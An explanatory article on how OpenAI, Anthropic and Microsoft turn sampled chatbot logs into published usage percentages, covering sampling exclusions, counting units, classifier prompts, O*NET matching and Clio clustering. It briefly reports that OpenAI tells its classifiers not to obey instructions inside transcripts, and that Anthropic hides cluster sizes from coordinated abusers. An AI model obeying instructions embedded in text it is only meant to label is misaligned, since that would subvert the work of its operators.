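# Measuring what people do with chatbots by running classifiers on private conversation logs

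## What usage figures are and who publishes them

Usage figures for chatbots are percentages that describe what people do with systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. A typical figure is the share of messages that ask for help with writing, or the share that are about work. The companies produce these figures from their own conversation logs, the stored records of what users and the chatbot wrote. They sample the logs, use a language model to sort the sample into categories, and publish only the totals.

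Researchers can instead survey people about their chatbot use. A survey can cover several chatbots at once and ask people why they use them, but the answers depend on memory and candour. Few people could say how many of their forty chatbot questions last month were about work, and some would rather not mention questions about a rash or a divorce. Survey and log figures can also differ widely because surveys count people and logs count use. In 2026 Anthropic linked the survey answers of about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their sessions. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, probably because managers use Claude for tasks other than managing. Respondents also reported that AI could do more of their work than the logs showed Claude doing in their occupations. That gap is weak evidence of bad memory, since respondents were reporting what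 AI could do, not what they had it do, and they used AI more than most people.

Logs record what people typed, so they don't rely on people's memory and rely much less on their candour. They are also private, and far too large for anyone to read. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when OpenAI published its first large usage study in September 2025. *Clio* (2024), which announced a tool for analysing Claude conversations, named privacy as the crucial obstacle to learning how people use Anthropic's models. Language models can address both problems, because a model can label a million messages without any employee reading one.

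Almost everything known from chatbot logs comes from the firms that own them. Anthropic concedes in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that a handful of labs hold the data, and that the analyses they publish often answer the lab's own questions rather than those of outside researchers.

### From one message to a percentage

A message is one thing a user sends, and a conversation is the whole thread it belongs to. If someone asks ChatGPT to rewrite a complaint to their landlord, then asks for a shorter version, then says thank you, the log holds three user messages and one conversation. OpenAI's percentages are shares of messages and Anthropic's are mostly shares of conversations, so a long thread counts for more in OpenAI's figures than in Anthropic's.

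Most messages are logged but never classified. OpenAI samples only from certain adult consumer accounts and now classifies one million messages a month. Even if each of those 700 million weekly users had sent only one message a week, that would be about one in three thousand messages.

If the landlord message is among them, software strips out names and other identifying details, and the message goes to a classifier, a program that assigns a label to a message or a conversation. Here the classifier is a language model that follows written instructions and must choose from a taxonomy, a fixed list of labels. OpenAI publishes its instructions in the documentation for the first version of its public dataset, so we can work out roughly how the classifier would label this message.

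One instruction tells the classifier to answer 1 if the user's last message, read in light of the earlier ones, is likely to be part of some work or employment, and 0 if not. Its example of a 1 is "rewrite this HR complaint", which is awkwardly close to the tenant's wording. A human reader would probably label the tenant's message 0, but could not be certain, because a shopkeeper might write the same words about the lease on the shop. The classifier works only from the text, and nobody asks the user whether the message was for work.

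Other instructions classify the same message differently. One divides messages into asking, doing and expressing, and the tenant's request is fairly clearly "doing", because it asks for a piece of text. Another assigns one of two dozen detailed topics, two of which fit the request: editing text that the user supplied, and help with personal writing or communication. The choice hardly affects the headline figures, because OpenAI merges both into a broader topic called Writing. A third matches messages to activities from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and the tasks they involve. "Edit written materials or documents" is one of the 332 permitted activities. OpenAI applies this classifier to American messages whether or not they are labelled as work, so a private letter to a landlord can be matched to one of these activities.

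Then comes the counting. OpenAI weights the messages slightly, so that each day of the month counts in proportion to its real traffic, and adds up the weights in each category. Before dividing, it adds random noise to the totals. This is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published figure can reveal about any one record. For work-related use the calculation comes to

$$\text{published share} = \frac{W + Z_1}{(W + Z_1) + (N + Z_2)}$$

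where $W$ and $N$ are the weighted counts of messages labelled work and not work, and $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the random noise. OpenAI rounds the result to three decimal places.

A wrong label on the tenant's message would change the work share by about one ten-thousandth of a percentage point. The error can become much larger when the classifier repeats the same mistake across many messages. The true share, or prevalence, is the fraction of messages that belong to a category, and the measured share is the fraction that the classifier assigns to it. If private letters of this sort made up 2% of all messages (an invented number) and the classifier labeled half of them as work, the measured share of work would be one percentage point above the true share, unless errors in the other direction canceled the difference.

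Sensitivity and specificity describe such errors. Sensitivity is the fraction of a category's true members that the classifier finds. Specificity is the fraction of non-members that it correctly leaves out, and one minus specificity is the false positive rate. Estimating either requires messages whose correct labels are known, which in practice usually means labels from people. Cohen's kappa is the common measure of how much two labellers agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

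### The main series

Anthropic's Clio, announced in December 2024, uses clustering, which groups similar conversations automatically without a preset list of categories. Claude then writes a title for each group. In a first run on one million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude, Anthropic found that web and mobile app development accounted for over 10%, education for more than 7% and business strategy and operations for nearly 6%. Anthropic also wanted Clio for safety work, and in September 2024 used it to find a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation in the network had broken the rules.

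The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on what Claude's use means for jobs and the economy. Its January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026), introduced measures that the company calls "primitives", which come from Claude's answers to fixed questions about each anonymised transcript, such as whether the use was personal, educational or for work, and whether Claude succeeded at the task. Earlier editions each drew on seven days of conversations, while the newest, from mid-2026, samples continuously. Anthropic found that conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, so a seven-day sample from that week would have badly overstated how much people use Claude for their taxes.

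OpenAI's first large study appeared in September 2025 as a working paper by the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard. According to OpenAI's announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*, the study drew on 1.5 million conversations. It classed 49% of messages as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing, and about 30% of consumer use as work-related. OpenAI also used the announcement for advocacy, presenting the growth in use as support for its belief that access to AI should be a basic right.

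OpenAI followed that single study with OpenAI Signals, a regular release of data that anyone can download. Signals reuses the study's classifier instructions. The first version covered 100,000 messages a month. Version 3.0, dated 26 October 2026, covers a million messages for each month from July 2024 to September 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) describes that version's new breakdown of 165 work activities across nearly 100 countries.

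However, the figures from the study and its successor do not form one continuous series. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026), an article for the marketing news site PPC Land, compares the two. In the 2025 study, non-work messages rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to more than 70% a year later. In version 3.0 of Signals, they rose from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026. The July 2024 figure is almost five points lower than the June 2024 figure, although the share was rising in both datasets. Since the share in Signals rose by about three-quarters of a point a month on average, the gap probably has more to do with how OpenAI drew and processed the samples than with anything users did that summer. The difference between the 70% from 2025 and the 67.8% from 2026 is therefore not evidence that work use has started to grow again.

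Microsoft has published studies of Copilot on a larger scale but less regularly. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes and Spielman, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations from machine-made summaries of each one. GeekWire reported that Microsoft left out business and school accounts. Richardson, Schoenegger and colleagues (2026) sorted over 500,000 health conversations from January 2026 into 12 kinds of intent and checked the classifier against labels from human experts.

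### The latest figures

The current numbers for ChatGPT are for September 2026. The numbers in the table come from Rijo (2026), *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, which covers all 24 spreadsheets in the October release.

| Share of consumer ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
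| Multimedia | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Work-related (any topic) | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Practical guidance, which covers how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and questions about health and fitness, has been the largest topic every month since March 2025. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, reports that seeking information accounts for about a fifth of messages, roughly the same share as writing, and that seeking information has risen less in this release than in earlier data. The last row overlaps with the others because each message gets a topic label and a separate label for whether it is work-related.

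These are shares of a total that has been growing, so a falling share need not mean falling use. OpenAI's 2025 study reported that work and non-work use were both still increasing. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out Codex, the company's coding agent, and warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical uses. The drop in technical help may therefore partly reflect programming that moved from ChatGPT to a product the data don't cover.

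The newest Economic Index puts personal use of Claude at around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. These figures cover ordinary chat and Cowork, a product in which Claude carries out longer tasks by itself. Anthropic also labels what each conversation produced. The most common outputs are explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%), and guidance (11%).

OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage figures are not directly comparable because the companies use different categories. ChatGPT likely is used somewhat more for private life and Claude more for work, since computing and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude use. But OpenAI sorts messages only into work and non-work, while Anthropic separates work, coursework and personal use. A student's essay therefore counts towards ChatGPT's 67.8% of non-work messages but not towards the 35% to 50% of Claude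 use classed as personal. The figures for "guidance" also measure different things. OpenAI's 28.1% is based on what users asked for in each message and includes tutoring, which Anthropic might well classify as explanation, while Anthropic's 11% is based on what Claude produced over a whole conversation.

Companies also publish one-off figures on particular subjects. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reported on 250,000 conversations from a single week. Politics, public policy or social issues came up in about 5.75% of American conversations on Claude.ai, and elections or voting in about 0.51%.

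### Where a figure can go wrong

The first step is choosing which conversations to count, and this choice can exclude a use entirely, as with Codex. The model that labels or groups the conversations may then misread them, or group them in a way that a person would not. Even if the model follows its instructions perfectly, the result depends on how someone worded the category, since "work" could reasonably include or exclude the shopkeeper's lease. Classifier errors also distort the measured share, especially for rare and sensitive categories, where a small false positive rate across many ordinary conversations can produce more false cases than real ones.

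Some labels go beyond topic to judgements, such as whether Claude succeeded, how skilled the user was or how much time the exchange saved. A transcript may not contain enough evidence for these judgements. Privacy protections change the numbers again before publication by adding noise and removing small groups.

Outsiders can check a company's percentages against conversations collected elsewhere, for instance through data donation, in which users export their chat histories and give them to researchers. People who volunteer their chats may differ from those who do not, so a mismatch does not show which figures are wrong. A direct check would require running a classifier on the company's own logs, which depends on what the company discloses and whom it gives access. In a 2026 pilot by Anthropic, three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude conversations, but Anthropic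 collected the data and gave them only aggregates.

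## Which conversations are counted

The percentages in OpenAI Signals describe only messages that were eligible for the sample. Eligible messages come from the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals generally manage themselves, and only from users who have declared an age of at least 18.

Increasing the sample from 100,000 messages a month in version 1.0 to a million in version 3.0 mainly makes estimates for small groups more precise. If 32.2% of messages are about work, a random sample of 100,000 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points, and a sample of a million has one of about 0.1. Both are far smaller than the 19-point fall in the work share since July 2024. But OpenAI calculates every series from the same global sample, so a small group might account for only 500 of the 100,000 messages, giving a margin of about 4 points. In version 3.0, the same group would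 account for about 5,000 messages, and the margin would be 1.3 points. A larger sample still leaves out messages that had no chance of selection.

The daily weights correct for changes in OpenAI's logging system, which made it sample some days more heavily than others. If a day carried 3% of a month's messages but supplied only 2% of the sample, each message from that day would count 1.5 times. OpenAI reports that in version 1.0 no weight exceeds 1.5 and the overall effect is minor. The weights balance only days, so they would not correct a sample that had too few messages from one country or one kind of account.

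### What OpenAI leaves out

According to the documentation Rijo quotes, version 3.0 excludes enterprise messages, Codex, deleted accounts and users who opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data. OpenAI says the data probably understate business use. How much they understate it depends on how much enterprise customers use ChatGPT. If enterprise customers sent one message for every nine sent on the consumer plans, and 90% of theirs were about work (both numbers are invented), the work share for September 2026 would be 38% instead of 32.2%.

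Accounts that universities and schools provide are missing too. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) warns that these exclusions make the consumer data understate educational as well as workplace use. Tutoring is probably a larger part of ChatGPT's total use than Signals suggests.

Leaving out Codex lowers the measured shares of programming and of work, and the effect has probably grown, since OpenAI thinks technical work is moving to coding agents. Technical help fell from 13.5% to 4.6% of messages over these 27 months, but the shares alone can't show how much of the fall comes from this move. One possibility is that about seven in ten technical messages disappeared, into Codex or elsewhere, while the number of other messages stayed the same. Another is that the number of technical messages stayed the same while all other messages together grew to a little more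 than three times their number. ChatGPT grew a lot over this period, so growth in other messages probably explains a good part of the fall.

Excluding users under 18, by contrast, probably raises the share of work conversations and lowers the share of tutoring, because few of them have jobs that involve writing reports or code and many have homework. The rule relies on the age that users declare, so conversations from a fifteen-year-old who claims to be 18 are still counted.

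OpenAI excludes people who opted out of training, and the effect of this is less clear. Some of them, such as lawyers and programmers, presumably handle confidential material, and excluding them would lower the measured share of work conversations. Others may want to keep conversations about their health or marriage out of a training set, and excluding them would lower the shares of those topics. The overall work share could therefore be too high or too low, while the shares of sensitive personal topics seem more likely to be understated than overstated.

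Excluding deleted accounts affects the older months most. Version 1.0 had 100,000 messages for July 2024 and version 3.0 has a million for the same month, so OpenAI presumably drew most of them long after people sent them. By then, people who had since deleted their accounts were no longer in the pool. The 2024 figures therefore over-represent people who kept their accounts for two years, while the September 2026 figures still include people who will later delete theirs. If people who stay use ChatGPT for work more than those who leave, the exclusion raises the work share for 2024 and exaggerates the fall since then. It would also help explain why version 3.0 starts with less non-work use than OpenAI's 2025 study found for almost the same date. That difference between people who stay and people who leave is a guess, but a plausible one, since Anthropic finds more work use among its long-standing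 users.

Excluding enterprise and Codex use probably lowers the measured work share far more than the age rule raises it, so the work share across everything OpenAI sells is very likely above 32.2%.

### Anthropic's separate samples

For the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic randomly sampled a million conversations from the Free, Pro and Max plans of Claude.ai, its consumer product, and a million records from its API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. Both samples came from the week of 13 to 20 November 2025. The March edition, *Learning curves* by Anthropic (2026), did the same for 5 to 12 February.

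Anthropic reports the two samples separately. In November, 74% of API records were about work, compared with 46% of Claude.ai conversations. Their average, 60%, would not be a reliable estimate of work's share of all traffic, because the samples are the same size by design and the real traffic volumes may differ.

The Claude.ai sample has no conversations from the plans that Anthropic sells to teams and large organisations, so it probably understates work use, much as Signals does. The API sample covers only traffic that comes to Anthropic directly, which leaves out companies that buy Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Those companies are probably larger and more established on average, so the sample may over-represent start-ups and individual developers, although it is hard to say how that affects the mix of tasks.

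API records are also much smaller units than conversations. Each is a single prompt and its response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, because the data doesn't link a request to earlier ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits a job into many small requests, and the classifier labels each as a separate task. An afternoon of debugging can therefore add dozens of records to the pool Anthropic samples from, while having Claude summarise a report may add one. This raises coding's share of API records well above its share of the jobs people set out to do.

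The boundary between the samples also affects trends. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API, in relative terms. Many programmers had probably moved from Claude.ai to Claude Code, but the Claude.ai data alone could make it look as if they were losing interest in Claude.

A one-week sample can also fall in an unusual week. Both weeks ran from Thursday to Thursday, so each included one weekend, but schools in several countries were on holiday during the second. Coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November to 12% in February. PPC Land reports that the drop was 5 points in countries where students were in school and 12 points where they were on break. If coursework would have fallen by 5 points everywhere without the holidays, then the holidays account for only about 2 points of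 the overall 7-point drop.

Personal use rose from 35% to 42% between the same two samples. Part of the rise came from students asking for less help with coursework, because the shares must add up to 100%. If coursework's fall to 12% had been the only change, personal use would have risen to 38% and work from 46% to 50%. Instead, work stayed at about 46%, and personal use rose four points more than the drop in coursework explains. New users probably made up much of the difference. Anthropic observed more sign-ups from casual users beginning around February, and PPC Land adds that Anthropic's Super Bowl advertising brought in many first-time users in the same period.

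In June 2026, Anthropic introduced continuous sampling that is dense enough to show hourly patterns, and it now publishes monthly totals. It also combines chat with Cowork and reports the API separately. A month of data reduces the effect of an unusual week, and daily figures reveal it, but the change makes comparison with older editions harder. If every day has equal traffic, the new weekday and weekend figures for personal use average out to about 39% over a week, a little below February's 42%. This difference is not good evidence that personal use has fallen, because the newer figure includes Cowork, where a larger share of use is probably for work than in chat.

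### Messages, conversations, users or tokens

Even with an agreed sample, the result depends on whether the company counts messages, conversations or users. Suppose ten people use a chatbot in one week. One is a programmer who sends 200 messages about code in 2 conversations. The other nine each send 2 messages about their health in 1 conversation. Code is the topic for 10% of the users and about 18% of the conversations, but about 92% of the messages.

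| Unit | Coding | Health | Coding's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 200 | 18 | 91.7% |
| Conversations | 2 | 9 | 18.2% |
| Users | 1 | 9 | 10.0% |

All of these shares are correct, but they give different impressions of how people use the chatbot. It looks like a programming tool that gets a few health questions when researchers count messages, as OpenAI does in Signals, but mainly like a source of health advice when they count conversations, as Anthropic does for Claude.ai.

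A company could also count tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Token counts track the computing used more closely than message counts do. Anthropic finds that, among work conversations, those about building apps use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth of the median. If the programmer's two conversations and the nine health conversations followed those ratios, coding would take up 77% of the tokens. The real figure would probably be higher, since a conversation with 100 messages is much longer than most.

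Real usage is less lopsided than the example, but the same problem affects the published numbers. In a sample of messages, a person who sends forty a day counts forty times as much as a person who sends one. ChatGPT's work share of 32.2% could mean that nearly all users ask about work now and then, or that a minority of heavy users ask about little else. A share of messages can't distinguish these two cases, which would have quite different implications for the labour market.

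Counting users would answer that question, but it requires a rule for people who do several things. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses such a rule for languages. It counts weekly active users, meaning people who sent at least one message in the seven days before the start of the month, and assigns each user the language they use in the most messages. It finds that over half of active users mainly write in a language other than English. Under this rule, a bilingual user who writes 60% of her messages in English counts only as an English speaker. A similar rule for topics would hide nearly everything that people do only occasionally, which for most people probably includes asking about their health. The alternative is to count everyone who asked about a topic at least once, but then the shares add up to more than 100%.

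Anthropic's 2026 survey came closer to giving users equal weight. It sampled at most 20 sessions per respondent to describe how they used Claude, so someone with hundreds of sessions could not dominate. It also dropped respondents with fewer than five sessions, because so few sessions give little evidence of a person's habits. This made the results less representative of casual users.

User messages are a worse unit of measurement now that people use agents. According to Anthropic, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, whereas the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. A count of user messages would give the first post 13 times the weight of the second. A count of API records could have the opposite bias, since one prompt to an agent can set off many requests. As people give agents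 longer jobs, shares of user messages will increasingly understate the work agents do, even in a sample that includes agent sessions.

### When the users change

The total can also move when no individual user does anything different. Let $w_g$ be the share of all messages that a group of users $g$ sends, and $s_g$ the share of that group's messages that are about work. The overall work share is then

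$$S = \sum_g w_g s_g$$

Suppose that early users of a chatbot ask about work in 60% of their messages and newcomers in 20%, and that neither group changes its habits. When early users send 80% of the messages, the overall work share is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%. When so many newcomers have joined that early users send only 30% of the messages, the work share is 32%. The percentages within the groups are invented, but the two totals are close to the real ones for ChatGPT in July 2024 and September 2026.

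The people who use ChatGPT have changed. Rijo reports that the share of messages from users with typically feminine first names rose from 42.2% in July 2024 to 51.8% in September 2026. These figures cover only users whose names OpenAI can classify, and OpenAI classifies a name only if more than 95% of the people who have it are of one gender. The share of messages from adults aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% to 30.6%, while the share from people aged 65 and over rose from 0.9% to 2.7%.

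These shifts are too small to explain much of the fall in the work share. Even if one gender had used ChatGPT only for work and the other never had, the 9.6-point shift in the gender mix could have lowered the work share by at most 9.6 points, half of the actual fall. If the work shares of the two genders differed by a more realistic 10 points, the shift would account for about 1 point. The changes in age partly cancel out, because retired people and many students presumably both ask little about work. Growth in countries where people use ChatGPT less for work doesn't seem to be the main reason either, because Rijo finds the same changes in most of the roughly 150 countries in the data.

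That leaves two main explanations. Newcomers may want different things from ChatGPT than early users of the same age, gender and country did, or the early users may have started asking about other things. Work moving to Codex or enterprise accounts would also look like a change in what early users ask about. The Signals files split usage by country, age, first name, plan and US state, but not by when people signed up, so they can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

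Anthropic has compared Claude users by when they signed up. In February 2026, people who had joined a year earlier used it for personal matters in 38% of their conversations, against 44% for the newest users. People who had joined at least six months earlier were also 7 percentage points more likely to be using it for work. Because this compares different people at one moment, it doesn't establish that people turn to more serious uses as they gain experience, though Anthropic does favour learning as an explanation for some of its other results. The early users may have been more technical from the start. Anthropic also points out that it can't see the people who signed up a year earlier and then left. If people who came for casual uses were more likely to quit, the remaining users would look more serious even if none of them had changed.

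To tell these apart, researchers can repeatedly measure a cohort, a group of people who signed up during the same period. OpenAI did this in June 2026 with 0.1% of the accounts created between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026, whose activity it tracked until the end of May. It compared how many messages users sent in the latest 28 days with how many they sent in their first 28 days. Six months after signing up, they were sending 50% more messages a day. They had also tried twice as many kinds of task, out of 53 that a classifier could recognise.

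This is better evidence of changing behaviour than a comparison of old and new users, but it has weaknesses. Only accounts opened by the end of November 2025 could reach six months before the data ended, so the six-month result covers only people who joined in the first six or seven weeks of the window, while the results for the first months of use include people who joined later. The mix of users therefore changes along the curve, which following a cohort is meant to prevent. If people who stopped using ChatGPT are dropped from the average instead of counted as zero, the 50% also describes only those who stayed. The count of tasks is also cumulative, so it cannot fall. If a person makes one picture in November and never makes another, picture-making is still included in their count in May.

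The rise in messages per user can also change the overall percentages. If long-standing users send more messages each month, they count for more in a share of messages, even when they ask about the same things in the same proportions. To allow for this, OpenAI could take accounts opened in the summer of 2024 that were still active in September 2026, compute the work share for each user, and then average across users. If that average had stayed level while the overall share fell by 19 points, the likely cause would be newcomers or the changing weight of heavy users. If it had fallen almost as far, existing users must have changed what they use ChatGPT for, or moved their work to a product that Signals leaves out.

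## How a language model labels and groups conversations

A company can turn its sample of conversations into a short table of percentages in two main ways. OpenAI has a language model choose from a fixed list of labels, while Anthropic's Clio forms groups first and then names them.

### OpenAI's instructions

The transcripts that OpenAI's classifiers label are usually full of instructions, and a language model given "write a poem about the sunset" might write the poem instead of labeling the message. OpenAI therefore prompts the work classifier and the intent classifier not to follow any instructions in the transcript.

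The instructions for labeling messages as work or non-work are the shortest. Besides the HR complaint, OpenAI's only example is a non-work message asking whether ice reduces pimples. The classifier has no "unclear" option, so it has to guess on every ambiguous message, and those guesses count as much as the labels on obvious ones.

OpenAI classifies the intent of a message as asking, doing or expressing. Asking means seeking information or advice to be better informed or make better decisions. Doing means requesting a task, including any output that the model mostly creates, such as an email, a table or some code. Expressing covers everything else, so a "thank you" from the tenant in the earlier example counts as expressing. On its public data page, however, OpenAI describes expressing as conveying views or feelings. Readers of that page could easily take the expressing share (11% in the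 2025 study) as a measure of how often people confide in ChatGPT, when some of it is probably thanks and small talk.

The topic classifier chooses from 24 detailed labels. Nearly all come with about five sample messages, some in French or Spanish. If a conversation covers several things, the classifier must go by the last message. OpenAI then merges the 24 labels into the seven topics it publishes.

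| Published topic | Detailed labels that OpenAI merges into it |
|---|---|
| Practical guidance | How-to advice; tutoring; creative ideas; health, beauty and fitness |
| Writing | Editing the user's text; personal messages; translation; essays and summaries; fiction |
| Seeking information | Specific facts; products to buy; cooking |
| Technical help | Programming; calculation; data analysis |
| Multimedia | Making images; analysing images; other media |
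| Self-expression | Small talk; relationships and personal reflection; games and role play |
| Other/unknown | Questions about the chatbot; other requests; unclear requests |

Self-expression is a topic and expressing is an intent, and a message can easily have one label without the other. For example, when a husband asks what to do about his angry wife, the topic of his message is self-expression, but the intent is probably asking.

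Merging labels into topics makes the published shares more reliable, because a mix-up between two labels in the same topic doesn't change that topic's total. Mix-ups between topics do change the totals, and some topics are hard to tell apart. OpenAI gives "How do black holes work?" as an example of tutoring, which belongs to practical guidance, and "What is regenerative agriculture?" as an example of specific facts, which belongs to seeking information. Both are requests for a basic explanation, but they count toward different topics. Some of practical guidance's lead over seeking information therefore depends on where the model puts questions like these.

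Topic names can also be misleading. OpenAI's examples for the "other media" label, which is part of the Multimedia topic, include slides for a tax law conference and a spreadsheet of mortgage payments. Multimedia's rapid growth since July 2024 may therefore include a good deal of office work as well as pictures.

### Three messages labelled

The table shows the labels that these instructions would most plausibly produce for three invented messages.

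| Message | Work? | Intent | Detailed label | Published topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a Python function that finds duplicate orders in our sales table." | Yes | Doing | Programming | Technical help |
| "How long should I roast a chicken?" | No | Asking | Cooking | Seeking information |
| "I'm fasting for Ramadan and feel faint. Would it be wrong to stop today?" | No | Asking | Health, specific facts or personal reflection | Practical guidance, seeking information or self-expression |

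The first message is easy to classify. The word "our" suggests that it is about work, and the published topic would be technical help whether the classifier chose programming or data analysis.

The second, about roasting a chicken, is also easy to label, but the label is odd. OpenAI counts all cooking questions as seeking information, yet it treats a question about replacing a flat tyre as how-to advice, which falls under practical guidance.

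The third fits badly because none of the 24 labels covers religion. The user has a medical worry, a question about religious rules and perhaps a guilty conscience, and each points to a different published topic. The classifier could answer "other", but OpenAI tells it that this should be "pretty rare", which makes a named label more likely. Whichever label it picks, the published figures won't show that the user asked about religion.

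### Matching conversations to O\*NET

To compare chatbot use with the labour market, companies match conversations to O\*NET, which describes work at several levels of detail. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of 200,000 American conversations with Bing Copilot, gives the number of entries at each level.

| Level in O\*NET | Number of entries | Who matches conversations to it |
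|---|---|---|
| Tasks, each specific to one occupation | About 19,000 | Anthropic |
| Detailed work activities | About 2,000 | |
| Intermediate work activities | 332 | OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Generalised work activities | 41 | |

The entry for Anthropic relies on Tomlinson and colleagues' description of the Economic Index. They chose the intermediate level for their study because its activities are fairly specific but still apply across occupations. If someone asks a chatbot to proofread a report, "Edit written materials or documents" fits whatever the person's job is. A classifier that labels tasks might have to choose between an editor's proofreading and a secretary's, often with no clue about the person's job. So when Anthropic attributes roughly 30% of Claude use to computing and mathematical occupations, it is counting tasks typical of those occupations, and some of the users will have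 had other jobs or none.

Another drawback of O\*NET's tasks is that they are compound, so it is often hard to tell which part of a task applies to a particular situation, as Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where can AI be used?*. If one task were writing, testing and documenting software, a request for documentation alone would match it and make Claude look useful for all three. Cai and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the tasks into about 16,000 single activities and arranging those into families. Tasks do suit a report about jobs, because each leads directly to an occupation, while an intermediate activity can belong to dozens.

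OpenAI and Microsoft use the same 332 activities but count them differently. OpenAI's classifier picks the single activity that best fits the user's messages and gives a one-sentence explanation. It returns −1 if the messages are unclear or fit no activity. In OpenAI's examples, a request for a discounted cash flow analysis becomes "Calculate financial data", and "french revolution causes" becomes "Research historical or social issues". As with the tenant's letter, a match doesn't mean that anyone was paid, and the second request looks more like homework.

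Tomlinson and colleagues looked for every activity that matched a conversation, separately for what the user wanted and what Copilot did. If someone asks how to fix a printer, the user's goal is to diagnose an equipment problem, while Copilot's action is to explain or teach. The two sets of activities did not overlap in 40% of conversations.

To match conversations to O\*NET activities, OpenAI's GPT-4o first summarised the user's goal and Copilot's action in the style of an activity title, and wrote four rewordings of each. Software then ranked the 332 activity titles by how close they were in meaning to these summaries. GPT-4o went down the ranking 20 titles at a time, deciding whether each one matched. On average it found about three activities on the user's side and six on Copilot's. A conversation with $k$ matching activities added $1/k$ to the count of each, so that complicated conversations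 didn't count for more than simple ones.

The choice between one label and many can change the results considerably. Suppose 100 conversations each consist mainly of editing a report but also involve checking a few sums. OpenAI's rule would give editing 100% and calculation 0%, while Microsoft's would give each 50%. OpenAI's rule hides activities that are usually secondary, and Microsoft's gives a minor activity as much weight as the main one.

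People also find this kind of matching hard. When Tomlinson and colleagues had people label 195 conversations, kappa was about 0.51 between people and about 0.40 between people and the model. Raw agreement between people and the model was well over 90%, because nearly all of the 332 answers for any conversation are an obvious "no". If two labellers each chose three activities and had only one in common, they would still agree on 328 of the 332 answers (98.8%), but their kappa would be about 0.33. So I would put little weight on small differences between neighbouring activities, and more on broad patterns, such as the large share of conversations that involve gathering and explaining information.

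Changes in the procedure can also affect how many activities are found. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied nearly the same method to 105,000 conversations with M365 Copilot Chat, which Microsoft sells mainly to companies. It limited the candidates to the 20 best-ranked activities for each conversation and used a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini. It found 1.7 activities per conversation on the user's side and 3.3 on Copilot's, a little over half as many as in the earlier study. Office workers may bring simpler requests, but the shorter list of candidates or the different model could also explain the drop.

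### How Clio groups conversations

Someone using Clio has to choose which attributes of a conversation to extract, but doesn't have to supply a list of topics. Anthropic calls these attributes facets. Software can count some of them directly, such as the number of turns, but a language model has to read the transcript to extract others. In the version Anthropic described in 2024, a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, answered questions such as what the user's overall request was. It answered in at most two sentences of English and left out names and other identifying details. Clio groups conversations by these answers, so asking what people requested produces clusters of requests, while asking how they phrased it would produce clusters of prompting styles.

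One of Anthropic's examples comes from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's models. A player of the online game Jailbreak asked why their crew would want to play ranked matches while the top crews were online. Claude summarised this as a request for reasons to play such matches other than improving one's skills. The summary kept the name of the game, although the published instructions forbid proper nouns.

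Another model then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Summaries with similar meanings get nearby coordinates. Because Clio embeds the summary and not the conversation, a request that the summary leaves out doesn't affect the conversation's coordinates.

Next comes the clustering, for which Anthropic mainly uses a standard algorithm called k-means. It starts with $k$ provisional centres and assigns each conversation to the nearest one. Then it moves each centre to the average position of its conversations, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. The aim is to make the following sum small:

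$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of conversation $i$, and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the centre of the cluster that contains it. Anthropic sets $k$ based on the sample size, and $k$ can be in the many thousands. The company keeps the exact values secret because they would help people running coordinated abuse work out how much traffic they could send without forming their own cluster.

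K-means always returns $k$ clusters, whether or not the data fall into $k$ natural groups. Anthropic thinks they don't, and describes types of conversation as a continuum. The borders between clusters are therefore partly arbitrary, like those between age groups in a survey.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, wrote a two-sentence description of each cluster and a name of at most ten words. It was given 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries from outside it. The outside summaries help the model find a name that distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours.

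To protect privacy, Anthropic then drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model checks the names and descriptions of the remaining clusters for private details and removes any clusters that contain them. Anthropic skips both steps in safety investigations, because it wants to find small groups of abusers and trace them to their accounts. When it uses Clio for research it publishes, it can't report rare uses, because it has dropped the small clusters.

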